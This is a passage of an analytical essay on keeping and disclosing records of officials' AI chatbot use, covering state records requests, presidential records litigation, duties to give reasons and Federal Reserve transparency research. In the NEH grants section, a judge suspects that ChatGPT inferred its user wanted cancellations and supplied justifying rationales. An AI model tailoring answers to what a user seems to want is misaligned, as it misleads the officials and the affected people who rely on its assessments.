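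The logs revealed things that the finished documents could not. When Bellingham's mayor wrote to support a grant for a victims' coordinator at the Lummi Nation, a Native American tribe, her assistant had ChatGPT draft the letter and told it to include some facts about violence in Native communities. An investigator who saw only the letter might assume that the city had supplied those facts. About half of the final letter's sentences matched the chatbot's output fully or partly. (Zansberg overstates this slightly when he says that half the letter was copied word for word.)

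In Everett, ChatGPT wrote an entire letter from the mayor to a member of Congress from a three-sentence prompt. The mayor couldn't remember whether her staff had told her about this. State guidance calls for labels on AI-generated documents, but Cascade PBS found none in the records it reviewed. A label would have warned the congressman, and reporters were able to discover that it was missing because they had the ChatGPT log.

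These releases may not have been complete. The cities blacked out some confidential details, including material about an active police investigation. Some conversations also ended with the employee asking ChatGPT how to export their history, probably because they had just heard about the request. This suggests the cities relied on individual employees to hand over their own logs, with the same risk of undetected deletions as in Kingsland.

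Pennsylvania reached a very different result. WVIA's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials' AI conversations may be limited* describes how the news organisation WITF requested ChatGPT logs from more than two dozen state agencies. Governor Josh Shapiro's office refused, arguing that the conversations were working papers for employees' personal use and internal deliberations before a decision. The state's Office of Open Records, which hears appeals against refusals, largely agreed. The National Law Review dates the ruling to 12 January 2026.

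The Office of Open Records exempted some individual, unshared conversations as personal working papers, but found that the state couldn't withhold all of the conversations that staff had shared or reviewed as part of an AI pilot programme. If the port adviser worked in Pennsylvania, she might make her conversation easier to obtain by forwarding it to a colleague for checking. That gives her an unfortunate reason not to ask for a check that might catch a mistake.

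Shapiro's AI policy allows generative AI only for drafting material that an employee reviews before publication, and his office argued that research and initial drafting were exempt from disclosure. As WVIA notes, most AI use could therefore stay hidden if every employee followed the policy. The policy also requires staff to disclose which AI system and version they used, but the public can't easily check whether they do so without seeing the logs.

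The state did release one conversation, in which an employee asked ChatGPT to summarise an article on housing reform and then asked whether other states had succeeded with similar ideas. Some of the answers resembled parts of Shapiro's later housing plan. His administration said the summary had not meaningfully influenced the plan. That may well be true, since housing advocates commonly propose the same reforms, but readers can't tell from the log alone.

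WVIA describes the conversation in this log as part of a pilot programme that ran throughout 2024, but names the model as ChatGPT 5.2, which came out later. Either the programme continued for longer or one of the details is wrong. A proper decision record would include the date and model version with the conversation, so readers could tell which.

States differ in what they release partly because their records laws differ. WVIA describes Washington's law as more open than Pennsylvania's. The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition reports that the Texas Department of Transportation released many employee conversations with ChatGPT, while Colorado Springs withheld its mayor's chatbot interactions under exemptions for deliberations and for work prepared for elected officials. The same prompts from the port adviser, typed for the same purpose, could therefore be public in one state and withheld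 in another.

### Whether a president has to keep records

The Presidential Records Act of 1978 combines all three duties for American presidents. As Judge John Bates explains in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *American Historical Association v. Trump* (2026), the president must take steps to document his official decisions adequately and preserve the records. The records typically become open to public requests no later than five years after he leaves office, but he can restrict some categories, including confidential requests for advice, for up to 12 years.

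The Act makes no special provision for AI, but it covers electronic material that the president and his staff create in their official work. If the port decision belonged to a president, his adviser's prompts would probably count as records. He could dispose of them if they lacked value, but he would first have to get the written views of the Archivist, who heads the National Archives. If the Archivist decided to notify Congress, the president would also have to wait at least 60 days. That is much slower than deleting an intermediary record as soon as the briefing exists.

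On 1 April 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the Act was unconstitutional because Congress had exceeded its powers and intruded on the president's. In 1977 the Supreme Court had upheld an earlier law that required Richard Nixon to hand over his tapes. The office argued that this law was narrower and dealt with the extraordinary circumstances of Watergate, and that the Court had in any case decided wrongly.

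The next day, White House counsel David Warrington issued replacement guidance. Staff still had to preserve work-related material in any medium, but they had to keep text messages only if they were the sole record of a decision or action, or contained unique information. Roll Call's *Judge rules that Trump cannot ignore Presidential Records Act* (2026) reports that the guidance did not cover the president's or vice president's own documents.

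Historians, press-freedom groups and government watchdogs sued, and on 20 May Bates ordered most White House staff to comply with the Act while the case continued. He held that the Act was probably constitutional because Congress can designate future presidential records as federal property and regulate them. His best answer to the complaint that compliance was a burden was that presidents, including Trump in his first term, had complied for almost 50 years, and that Warrington's own guidance imposed similar work on staff.

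Bates was less convincing when he suggested that the absence of another Watergate shows the Act is working. There is no similar presidency without the Act for comparison, and the trial of police cameras in Washington showed that keeping records doesn't reliably change behaviour.

His order has a large gap. It covers the chief of staff and the National Security Council, among others, but not Trump or Vice President JD Vance, according to CBS News' *Judge orders White House staff to comply with presidential records law*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found three kinds of record at particular risk: those that staff create on personal devices, those that the president or vice president creates, and those that the president discards. An aide who used a chatbot on her own phone to draft advice about the port would have to preserve the conversation. If the president typed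 the question himself, the Act would still apply, but the order would not.

The American Historical Association (2026), one of the groups that sued, explains that the order also tells staff not to create or send presidential records through texts or disappearing messages unless they copy an official account. A chatbot isn't obviously a messaging account, so an aide might not realise that the order's general duty to preserve records covers it. The White House could remove that doubt by naming chatbots in its instructions.

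The government appealed, arguing among other things that the Act burdens the White House and could discourage candid advice. The appeals court heard the case on 16 October. *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* (Foretek, 2026) describes judges pressing the government's lawyer to say where the president's authority over his work documents would end. Tough questions only weakly predict how judges will rule, and news outlets have not reported a decision since.

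The dispute may be easier to resolve if courts and Congress treat keeping records and disclosing them as separate duties. KJZZ's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) quotes Michael Edney, a conservative lawyer who criticises the Act but thinks Congress could probably pass a "thoughtful" law on preserving records. He objects to provisions that give Congress automatic access and presume that the public will eventually see the records.

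A president's records are worth preserving even if the public has to wait to see them. John Bellinger, who advised the National Security Council under George W. Bush, told KJZZ that he and his colleagues sometimes requested Bill Clinton's papers to find out what Clinton had discussed with foreign leaders. Often a written document was the only record of the conversation. A new president deciding whether to close the same port might likewise need to know what an earlier AI briefing recommended, which sources it used, and whether the cargo turned out to be clean.

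## Whether the record meets legal duties to give reasons

Suppose the shipping company obtains the port file and asks a court to declare the closure unlawful. The judges will mostly check whether the minister had the power to close the port, whether she acted fairly, and whether her reasons support what she did. They won't decide whether 60% was the right estimate.

Public law requires reasons partly so that the company can tell whether a challenge is worth the money. Judges also need them, because closing the port to punish a critic could look the same from outside as closing it for fear of contamination. Experimental evidence is mixed on whether writing reasons makes officials think harder, as lawyers often claim.

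### Reasons given at the time

American courts judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it decided. The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had relied on a misreading of earlier court rulings to stop a utility company's managers from converting shares they bought during a reorganisation. The Supreme Court refused to uphold the order on a better ground that the government's lawyers offered later. The commission then reached the same result with new reasons, which the Court accepted in 1947. Likewise, the shipping company could win its case and the minister could still close the port again by recording better reasons.

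In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the US Supreme Court applied the same idea to a decision with no written reasons. The Transportation Secretary had approved a motorway through a park in Memphis, and his side later explained why in sworn statements written for the lawsuit. The Court held that these statements were not enough, and that the lower court had to review the full record that was before the Secretary when he decided.

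English courts allow a little more. In *Ermakov* (1995), a council told a homeless man that it didn't believe he had suffered harassment in Greece. In court, a housing officer gave a different reason, that the man could reasonably have stayed there anyway. The Court of Appeal held that officials can use later evidence to clarify their reasons, but generally not to replace them.

European Union law imposes a firmer duty to give reasons. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state their reasons, and Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights makes reasons part of the right to good administration. The EU's courts normally expect an institution to give its reasons with the decision, so one that gave none can't supply them later in court. Both articles are aimed at the EU's own institutions, so a national minister would mostly be subject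 to her own country's rules.

The port rationale does well on timing because the minister wrote it at 10:50, before anyone complained, and a trusted timestamp can prove that. Under *Ermakov*, she could later tell a court what she had meant by "this kind of cargo", but she could not replace her written reason by saying that smuggling had been her real worry.

A decision with good reasons can still be unlawful because of a factual mistake. In *E v Home Secretary* (2004), the Court of Appeal in England held that a mistake can have this effect if it is clearly established, it mattered to the outcome and the challenger wasn't responsible for it. The forged inspection report might therefore make the closure unlawful even though the minister's rationale was honest. Her file would help the company prove that the mistake mattered, because she wrote that the report was her main reason for raising her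 estimate.

### Whose reasons they are

Courts allow officials to adopt reasons that someone else drafted. In *Vavilov* (2019), the leading Canadian case on judicial review, an official had cancelled the citizenship of a man born in Toronto to Russian spies. Her letter was brief, so the Supreme Court of Canada looked for her reasons in the report an analyst had written for her. It found those reasons inadequate but did not object to her relying on an analyst.

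A legal problem arises when nobody seems to have made a decision. In *Pintarich* (2018), an Australian tax official entered details into a template, and a computer produced a letter that appeared to waive some of a taxpayer's interest if he paid a lump sum by a deadline. He paid, but the tax office then said he still owed the interest. A majority of the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office, holding that the letter wasn't a decision to waive the interest, because nobody had gone through the mental process of reaching one. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, partly because he thought that view fits badly with the increasing automation of government work.

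The majority's reasoning could harm either side in a dispute over AI advice. If software had issued the closure order without the minister's attention, the ministry might argue that there was no decision for a court to review, and the company might argue that there was no valid order to obey. The minister's 30% and 60% figures, and her reasons for moving from one to the other, are fairly good evidence that a person made the decision.

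The best-documented test so far comes from the US government's cancellation of more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants in April 2025. According to Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), two men in their twenties from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit in the president's office, ran the process. One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT a short description of each project and asked whether it related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The answer had to begin with yes or no and stay under 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI for the model, and neither man read the grant applications. ChatGPT's explanations went into a column headed "DEI Rationale".

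Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, didn't know that ChatGPT had written them. He tried to save some of the grants in an email to Fox, which also said that stopping the funding was "your decision". The cancellation letters carried McDonald's name, but DOGE staff drafted and sent them, and he presumed they had also typed his signature. McMahon concluded that DOGE had made the decision without legal authority.

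The government suggested that any bias in choosing the grants came from ChatGPT. McMahon rejected that argument because DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers. That reasoning seems clearly right, and it also applies to the port, because a minister who signs an order is responsible for its reasons even if they came from a briefing.

Her ruling is limited authority on the duty to give reasons because she declined to decide the grant holders' claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that normally governs how American agencies justify their decisions. She ruled for the grant holders because the cancellations violated free speech and equal protection and because DOGE lacked authority. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

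### The evidence that mattered

Reasons must also connect the evidence to the choice. In *State Farm* (1983), an American safety agency dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts because carmakers planned to fit mostly belts that people could detach. The Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational link between the facts and its decision. The agency hadn't explained why it didn't require airbags instead.

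Many of ChatGPT's rationales would fail that test. It labelled the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany as related to DEI because the project celebrated Dutch colonial architecture. It gave a museum's display of a whale skeleton the same label because the museum wanted the display to be "inclusive". When lawyers showed McDonald some of the rationales, he agreed that they didn't justify the label.

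McMahon suspects that ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. That is plausible, but she cites no test of it. The phrase "at all" makes a yes likely even without repeated requests, since nearly any history project relates to diversity in some way. An expert could compare the two explanations by rerunning the same descriptions with neutral wording, if someone had recorded the model version.

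Under English law, officials can give short reasons, as long as a reader can understand how they resolved the main disputed issues and isn't left with a substantial doubt about whether they got the law wrong. The House of Lords set out this test in *South Bucks v Porter* (2004), where it upheld a planning inspector's decision to let a Gypsy woman keep her mobile home on protected land. Canadian courts similarly expect officials to deal with the parties' central arguments.

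The port rationale probably meets a legal duty to give reasons. In about 150 words, the minister names the evidence that persuaded her and the best evidence against closing, and explains why holding only one ship wouldn't work. That explanation answers the *State Farm* objection about ignoring an obvious alternative. She also admits that she hadn't confirmed the report and hadn't opened 11 of the 12 documents. A court might forgive that in an emergency. It would be less forgiving if one of the unopened documents was a clean certificate from the shipping company, because her rationale would then fail to address the company's main argument, which she didn't know existed.

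Using AI doesn't by itself make reasons inadequate. In *Haghshenas* (2023), Canada's Federal Court considered a refused work permit and a complaint about Chinook, software that immigration officers use to process applications and that the immigration department says doesn't use AI. The judge said the test was whether the decision was reasonable, regardless of whether the government had used AI. That approach is sensible when the reasons are the officer's own, but it works less well when a model has written them.

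### How a log can help or hurt

A log is very helpful to an official whose stated reasons are real. If the company claimed that the ministry had invented the contamination scare afterwards, the timestamped estimates and the briefing would be strong evidence against that claim. Evidence that the official sometimes disagreed with the software would help too. Fox described ChatGPT's answers as an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could point to one grant that he had spared after reviewing a rationale and disagreeing with it. A log with 50 such entries would have made his description much more believable, but it wouldn't have removed the constitutional problem, because he had asked an unlawful question.

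A log hurts the decision-maker when it shows that the official reasons differ from the real ones. One version of the cancellation letter cited the agency's priorities and an executive order to eliminate activities that the law didn't require, but it didn't mention DEI or ChatGPT. Once the spreadsheets became public, the letter was no longer credible as a full account.

Ordinary emails can also reveal a gap between the stated reason for a decision and the actual one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Commerce Secretary said he wanted to add a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights law. The documents showed that he had wanted the question long before anyone mentioned voting rights, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court accepted that he could lawfully ask about citizenship but sent the decision back because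 his stated reason seemed contrived.

Honest but hurried officials have more cause to worry. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court disapproved of a lower court's decision to let lawyers question the Secretary of Agriculture about how thoroughly he had studied the file before setting fees at a stockyard. American courts still rarely allow such questioning without strong evidence of bad faith, unless the record is too thin to review. But a log can provide this kind of information without any questioning. The port file, for example, shows that the minister opened the briefing at 10:34 and decided at 10:50.

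That is a real disadvantage for officials, but it isn't a good argument against logs. The 16 minutes don't make the closure unlawful, since reading quickly isn't a legal error. And the humanities case suggests that a thin record can lead to far more intrusive questioning. The government first produced 27 documents (23 according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse) as its entire record of the cancellations, and none showed who had chosen the grants or how. In a December order, McMahon (2025, *Order*) called that record "far from complete" and found that the government hadn't searched its files in good faith. The government then had to hand over about 3,700 more documents, and both DOGE staff members testified at length about their thinking. Fox's testimony hurt the government at least as much as the spreadsheets did, because he told the lawyers that he agreed with ChatGPT's reasoning.

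### Which parts of the log reach the court

A court reviewing an American agency's decision normally looks at all the material that the decision-makers considered "directly or indirectly". The port briefing and the rationale would clearly count. The 12 documents probably would too, including the 11 that the minister didn't open, since the briefing summarised them for her. It is less clear whether the adviser's prompts and the raw draft would count. The minister never saw them, but what she read came from them, so the company could argue that she considered them indirectly.

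The ministry would reply that these were deliberations. American law gives the government a qualified privilege to withhold advice and opinions given before a decision, so that staff can speak frankly. In *Oceana v. Ross* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., went further and held that such material generally isn't part of the record unless there is evidence of bad faith.

It is unclear how well the privilege fits a language model. A model doesn't need protection to give frank advice, but an adviser's prompts can reveal what she was considering as clearly as a memo would. Other log entries, such as the time, the model version and the list of retrieved documents, look more like facts than advice. The ministry would have a weaker case for withholding those, and logging them separately from the prompts would make the dispute easier to settle.

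The privilege also depends on what the challenger claims. In the humanities case, McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order*, ordered the government to produce all 96 disputed documents it had withheld. She explained that the deliberative privilege "does not enter the picture at all" where a lawsuit is about the government's intent. Some of the documents also weren't deliberations, because they concerned how to carry out decisions officials had already made. The government claimed legal privilege over emails with DOGE's lawyers, but couldn't show that those lawyers were authorised to act for NEH. McMahon described her ruling as specific to the facts, so other judges may not go as far.

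If the shipping company argues only that the minister's reasons were too thin, the adviser's prompts could stay private. If it argues that the minister closed the port to punish the company, her motive is in dispute, and a judge is more likely to order the ministry to produce the prompts. When the adviser types a prompt, she can't know which argument the company will make.

British judges rely less on a formal record. A public authority defending a judicial review has a duty of candour, which requires it to explain fully and fairly how it reached the decision, including facts that hurt its case. The duty doesn't entitle the company to every log, but if the model's 70% changed the minister's mind, the ministry could hardly leave it out of a candid account.

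A log that reaches the court also has to be reliable. The government's first production omitted a "shared, collaboratively editable spreadsheet" that was the main tool for reviewing the grants, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Anyone with access could presumably have changed a "No" to a "Yes". Unless the software kept a version history, a judge would see only the final entry and would have to rely on witnesses to establish who made it. Tamper-evident logs are useful in court for this reason, although none of the cases on the duty to give reasons requires one.

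Officials should also expect the public to read the records that a court reviews. The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the groups that sued, has put the grant spreadsheets online. ACLS (2026) dates their release to 6 March, two months before the judgment.

### When a model drafts the reasons

In January 2026 ProPublica reported, from department records and interviews with six staff members, that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini model. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, reportedly told colleagues that getting a draft rule out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to notes of the meeting. A staff member briefed on one unpublished aviation rule said the department had already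 used AI to draft it. The department didn't respond to ProPublica's request for comment.

At a demonstration the month before, the presenter reportedly said that most of a rule's preamble is "word salad" that Gemini could write. But the preamble is where an agency explains its reasons, and it is the main text a court reads when it applies *State Farm* to a new regulation. An agency that treated the preamble as filler would be automating the part of the rule on which its legal defence depends. One attendee also recalled that Gemini's sample seemed to lack the actual text of the regulation.

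Scholars disagree about how serious a problem this is. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, told ProPublica that agencies should try these tools, but with a lot of scepticism, because producing many words doesn't make a good decision. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in 2017 that agencies could lawfully rely on machine learning if they explained what the system was for and showed that it worked. Their argument is persuasive for a model that predicts, for example, which lorries will fail an inspection, because the agency can compare the predictions with the results. It is harder to apply to a model that writes reasons, because there is no test set of correct explanations for a rule that nobody has written yet.

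When officials form their reasons matters more than who writes them down. If officials have chosen a rule and know why, a model can turn their notes into a preamble, as junior lawyers have always done. If they choose a rule and then ask the model to justify it, the reasons may be contemporaneous, well organised and responsive to the evidence without having influenced the choice. *Chenery* wouldn't rule out those reasons, because the agency did give them at the time.

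Courts in the older cases assumed that a detailed explanation required thought, which is no longer safe to assume. *Department of Commerce* offers a remedy for contrived reasons, but a challenger has to prove that they were contrived. In that case, emails to other departments in search of a justification revealed that the stated reason for the census question was contrived. An official who can get a justification from a model no longer needs to send such emails, so the prompt history may be the only trace left.

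### Building systems that courts can review

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh propose that organisations design automated decision-making with this kind of review in mind. They argue that explaining a model's output isn't enough, because many legal errors happen elsewhere in the process. An organisation might buy the wrong tool or use a sound one for an unsuitable purpose. They divide the process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and suggest keeping records at each stage.

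Their commissioning stage would have helped in the humanities case. Anyone writing a one-page note on why DOGE chose ChatGPT, what "DEI" meant and who would check the answers would have had to notice that two of those questions had no answer. In the port case, a similar note would cover why the ministry trusted a language model to estimate contamination, which the file on a single briefing leaves out.

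Researchers on algorithmic accountability have cited the proposal widely, but it seems to have influenced other designs more than courts. It is a framework, so it doesn't establish that judges reach better decisions with such records. It also lets the organisation under review choose what to record. Cobbe, Lee and Singh sensibly want records that suit the context rather than records of everything, but a ministry that expects to lose in court may use that discretion to leave out information that would hurt its case.

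Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that federal departments use to make administrative decisions or to help officials make them. A department must publish an assessment of a system's likely impact before using it, and must give affected people a meaningful explanation of the decision. At the two highest of four impact levels, a human must make the final decision. An official could satisfy that last rule by approving whatever the system recommends, so a court would still need evidence that the official had thought about the case.

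### Where nobody owes reasons

The law doesn't require public reasons for many of the most serious decisions. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't apply to the president. The Act also doesn't apply to military authority exercised in the field in wartime. English common law has no general duty to give reasons, although statutes and fairness often require them. Cabinets rarely explain how they reached a decision. If the port closure were a secret wartime order, the shipping company might never see a rationale.

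A record can still protect the person who decided. After the Second World War, a tribunal at Nuremberg tried the German general Lothar Rendulic on charges that included laying waste to northern Norway as his army retreated. The Soviet troops he feared didn't follow him, so the destruction turned out to be militarily unnecessary. But the tribunal acquitted him on that charge because it judged him on the situation as it had appeared to him at the time. To defend a decision the same way, a commander who relies on an AI assessment will need a record of the assessment as he saw it.

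Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argued in *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020) that written reasons can restrain officials even when only other officials read them. A lawyer with the right clearance from another department can object to a weak argument before anyone acts on it. The port minister could have a closed rationale reviewed in the same way, but this depends on the reader being free to disagree with her.

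Company directors generally don't owe outsiders reasons either. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, courts presume that directors acted properly if they were informed and honest and had no conflict of interest. But in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found that the directors of Trans Union had been grossly negligent when they approved the company's sale. They had met for about two hours, heard a 20-minute presentation, and seen no written study of what the company was worth. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from company officers and carefully chosen experts. Because a chatbot is neither an officer nor an expert, a board that approved a merger based on an AI briefing would be safer if it recorded who had checked the figures.

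## Whether mandatory records drive advice off the record

Directors who keep careful records are easier to defend in court, but they may also avoid asking questions that would look bad in court. Critics of decision records worry about this chilling effect, in which people say, ask or write less because someone may later read the record.

Mandatory records could change how officials use AI advice in three ways. If the port ministry logs every prompt, the minister may ask less, and close the port without looking into a doubt she had. She may ask elsewhere, such as a chatbot on her own phone. Her decision may then be as good as before, but the record will be wrong about how she made it. Or she may ask for show, typing careful questions for future readers after she has made up her mind. That could be worse than having no log, because an investigator might mistake these questions for her reasoning.

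Prompts are probably more sensitive than memos. Officials write a memo for a reader, so they leave out what they didn't know, briefly doubted or never seriously considered. A prompt history contains all of this. The minister might ask what ballast water is, whether the port inspectorate is competent, and what would happen if the navy towed the ship out to sea. These are reasonable questions, but any of them could make an embarrassing headline. She might also find it easier to ask a chatbot than a civil servant, who could think less of her. A rule that exposes prompts could therefore discourage more useful questions than one that exposes memos.

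### Why a watched expert may conform

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, shows mathematically how watching an expert can make their advice worse. Put in terms of the port, in his main example an adviser is equally likely to be good or bad, and a cargo is equally likely to be contaminated or clean. A good adviser always recognises contamination, but does no better than a coin toss when the cargo is clean. A bad adviser does no better than a coin toss in either case. The adviser doesn't know which she is, and cares only about seeming good.

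If her boss assumes that she reports honestly, he will judge her like this:

| Her advice | The cargo | Chance that she is a good adviser |
|---|---|---|
| "Contaminated" | Contaminated | 67% |
| "Contaminated" | Clean | 50% |
| "Clean" | Contaminated | 0% |
| "Clean" | Clean | 50% |

Saying "contaminated" never makes the adviser look worse than saying "clean", and sometimes makes her look much better, so she will say it even when she has seen nothing wrong. Her advice becomes worthless, and she is right only half the time. But if her boss sees only whether she turned out to be right, her best strategy is to report what she saw, and she is right five times in eight.

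The result depends on the adviser being better at recognising one kind of cargo than the other. If a good adviser also recognised clean cargoes at least three quarters of the time, she could report honestly even with her boss watching. Prat also finds that revealing advice is safer when the results are visible too, because fear of being proved wrong stops an adviser from conforming.

Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that judging people by results can also be harmful when one kind of mistake does more damage than the other. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the cargo is contaminated, and letting contaminated cargo through would do ten times as much damage as closing the port needlessly. The minister should close the port, but an adviser who wants to be proved right will call the cargo clean, because that is 80% likely to be correct.

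Prat's adviser can't improve her advice by working harder, and she can't take her doubts to another room. Real officials can do both.

### The transcripts that the Federal Reserve kept

The best evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. From the 1970s, staff taped its meetings to help them write the minutes. They recorded over the tapes but kept typed, nearly verbatim transcripts. Members believed that only the minutes survived, and most didn't learn about the transcripts until October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Federal Reserve (the Fed) to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new ones. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they expected privacy with what they said when they expected publication.

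Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that members would hold back "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions". Meade and Stasavage's *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008) tested this using meetings from 1989 to 1997. Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the other members responded, and then the committee voted. After 1993, members were less likely to disagree with him aloud, even after allowing for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts.

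Meade and Stasavage also checked the votes. The Fed had published those all along, so the transcripts shouldn't have affected them, and in their analysis they didn't. But the raw counts, which Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, took from Meade's data, are less tidy:

| Voting members only | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions on Greenspan's proposal | 325 | 320 |
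| Spoken disagreements | 48 | 27 |
| Spoken disagreements by governors | 17 | 5 |
| Dissenting votes | 35 | 13 |
| Dissenting votes by governors | 16 | 2 |

Spoken disagreements fell by 21 and dissenting votes by 22. The votes were already public, so publishing them can't simply explain their fall, and whatever does explain it may also have reduced spoken disagreements. Meade and Stasavage's controls may account for this, but the raw 44% fall in spoken disagreement is not a safe estimate of the chilling effect.

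Swank and colleagues suggest that the real argument moved to earlier, private meetings, as Greenspan had predicted to Congress. Disagreement fell much more among the Fed's governors, who all work in Washington and can easily meet beforehand, than among the committee's other members, most of whom run regional banks around the country. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, described the governors' meeting on the day before the committee met as "a much truer give-and-take".

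That fits fairly well with the idea that people asked their questions elsewhere, but Meyer arrived three years after the change. His account shows that private discussions took place after 1993, but it does not show that publication caused them.

### Fewer questions, more preparation

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used software to measure how the language of the meetings changed. They followed the 19 members who were serving when the news broke, from four years before it to four years after. They also compared members who were new to the Fed with colleagues who had 20 more years of experience there, on the theory that newcomers have more of a reputation to build. These are the changes in the discussion of interest rate policy, as a percentage of the average before the change:

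| Per member, per meeting | Average change | Extra change for newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | −29% | −52% |
| Separate statements | −16% | −34% |
| Numbers quoted | +45% | +78% |

Members spoke about 30% more words in total but gave fewer, longer speeches. Meyer believed his colleagues wrote out their remarks and read them aloud so that they would seem coherent five years later.

The average changes are weaker evidence than the comparison with newcomers. The Fed began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which might have removed short interruptions, and debates about the economy change from year to year. The comparison with newcomers avoids most of these problems because everyone in it attended the same meetings. Hansen and colleagues also repeated the comparison with a made-up date, October 1990, and found no similar pattern.

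Newcomers also became more likely to go along with Greenspan, by an extra 3.5%. That estimate is less reliable because it infers agreement from the topics members discussed. The direct record of spoken disagreement showed no significant difference between newcomers and veterans.

In the earlier part of each meeting, where members described the state of the economy, newcomers also quoted more numbers, by an extra 48%, but covered a wider range of topics. Hansen and colleagues interpret this as better preparation. A sceptic could say the figures were for show, since anyone can add them to a speech.

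The researchers tested whether newcomers were contributing more by measuring how much the topics one member raised reappeared in colleagues' later remarks. On this measure, newcomers' influence rose by an extra 2% to 7% within a meeting and an extra 1% to 6% from one meeting to the next. Their influence on Greenspan at the next meeting rose by 2% to 12%. The ranges come from three ways of comparing topics.

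The increase in newcomers' influence from one meeting to the next may be partly an illusion. If newcomers stick to what everyone is discussing, and the committee is still discussing it six weeks later, they will seem influential. The increase within meetings is more convincing, because newcomers' opening remarks had become less like their colleagues'. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity, but they don't claim that interest rate decisions improved.

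This suggests that logging at the port ministry would probably make the minister's advisers prepare better and ask fewer questions, and that the most junior advisers would change most. The effect on questions could be larger than at the Fed, because committee members had to attend the meetings and say something, while an adviser can close the ministry's chatbot and use her phone instead.

### Freedom of information and private messages

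The Fed published everything members said, apart from small redactions. Freedom-of-information laws are a milder test, because most documents are never requested, and officials can withhold some of those that are.

British ministers and senior civil servants have often complained that freedom of information laws make advice less frank. However, Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover of University College London studied the effects of the UK's Freedom of Information Act on central government, and reported in 2010 that they had found little sign of this. In 2012 a parliamentary committee heard from former officials who were sure that it happened, but the committee could not reach a firm conclusion.

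Much of this evidence is self-reported by officials, so it could overstate or understate the effect. Officials who dislike the law have a reason to exaggerate its harm, while those who have stopped writing things down may not want to admit it to a researcher because it sounds like evasion.

Individual cases show that some officials move their conversations off the record. In 2011 the Financial Times reported that Michael Gove, then education secretary, and his advisers had discussed government business on private email accounts. The Information Commissioner ruled the following year that such emails could fall under the Freedom of Information Act. In 2020 a senior Scottish civil servant reminded colleagues in a WhatsApp group that their messages could be released under freedom-of-information requests, and mentioned the "clear chat" button. The exchange became public because someone had kept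 the messages and the UK's Covid inquiry obtained them.

The Scottish exchange is unusually direct evidence of motive. More often, people use private messaging because it is quick, and would do so without any records law. Swank and colleagues cite work by Alasdair Roberts on governments that responded to these laws by changing how they kept records or failing to create them. These examples show that evasion happens but not how often, because successful evasion usually goes unnoticed.

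### Measuring what leaves no trace

The Fed's transcripts are valuable evidence because members didn't know they were being kept. A ministry can't repeat that experiment without deceiving its staff, and the deception would probably work only once.

A ministry can compare its chatbot logs from before and after a new record-keeping rule. Suppose staff used the ministry's chatbot for 100 sessions a week before the rule and 60 after it, while producing the same number of briefings. If the ministry's network also recorded 30 more visits a week to outside chatbots, most of the missing sessions probably moved there. The ministry couldn't tell from its logs whether the other ten moved to personal phones or never happened.

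An anonymous survey can get closer if it protects each person's answer. In one well-known method, the researcher asks, "In the past month, have you used an unlogged AI tool for an official decision?" Each official tosses a coin in private, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A yes therefore incriminates nobody. If 240 of 400 officials say yes, the calculation is:

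```
expected yes answers from heads    = 400 / 2 = 200
yes answers from truthful replies  = 240 - 200 = 40
share using unlogged tools         = 40 / 200 = 20%
```

The coin makes the estimate imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% after a new rule, the ministry would need about 1,470 officials in each survey. A large government could survey that many, but a single minister's office could not. The method also measures only whether officials ask elsewhere, not whether they ask less. Officials who ask less may not notice, and a question that never occurred to them is hard to report.

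### When a chat becomes evidence

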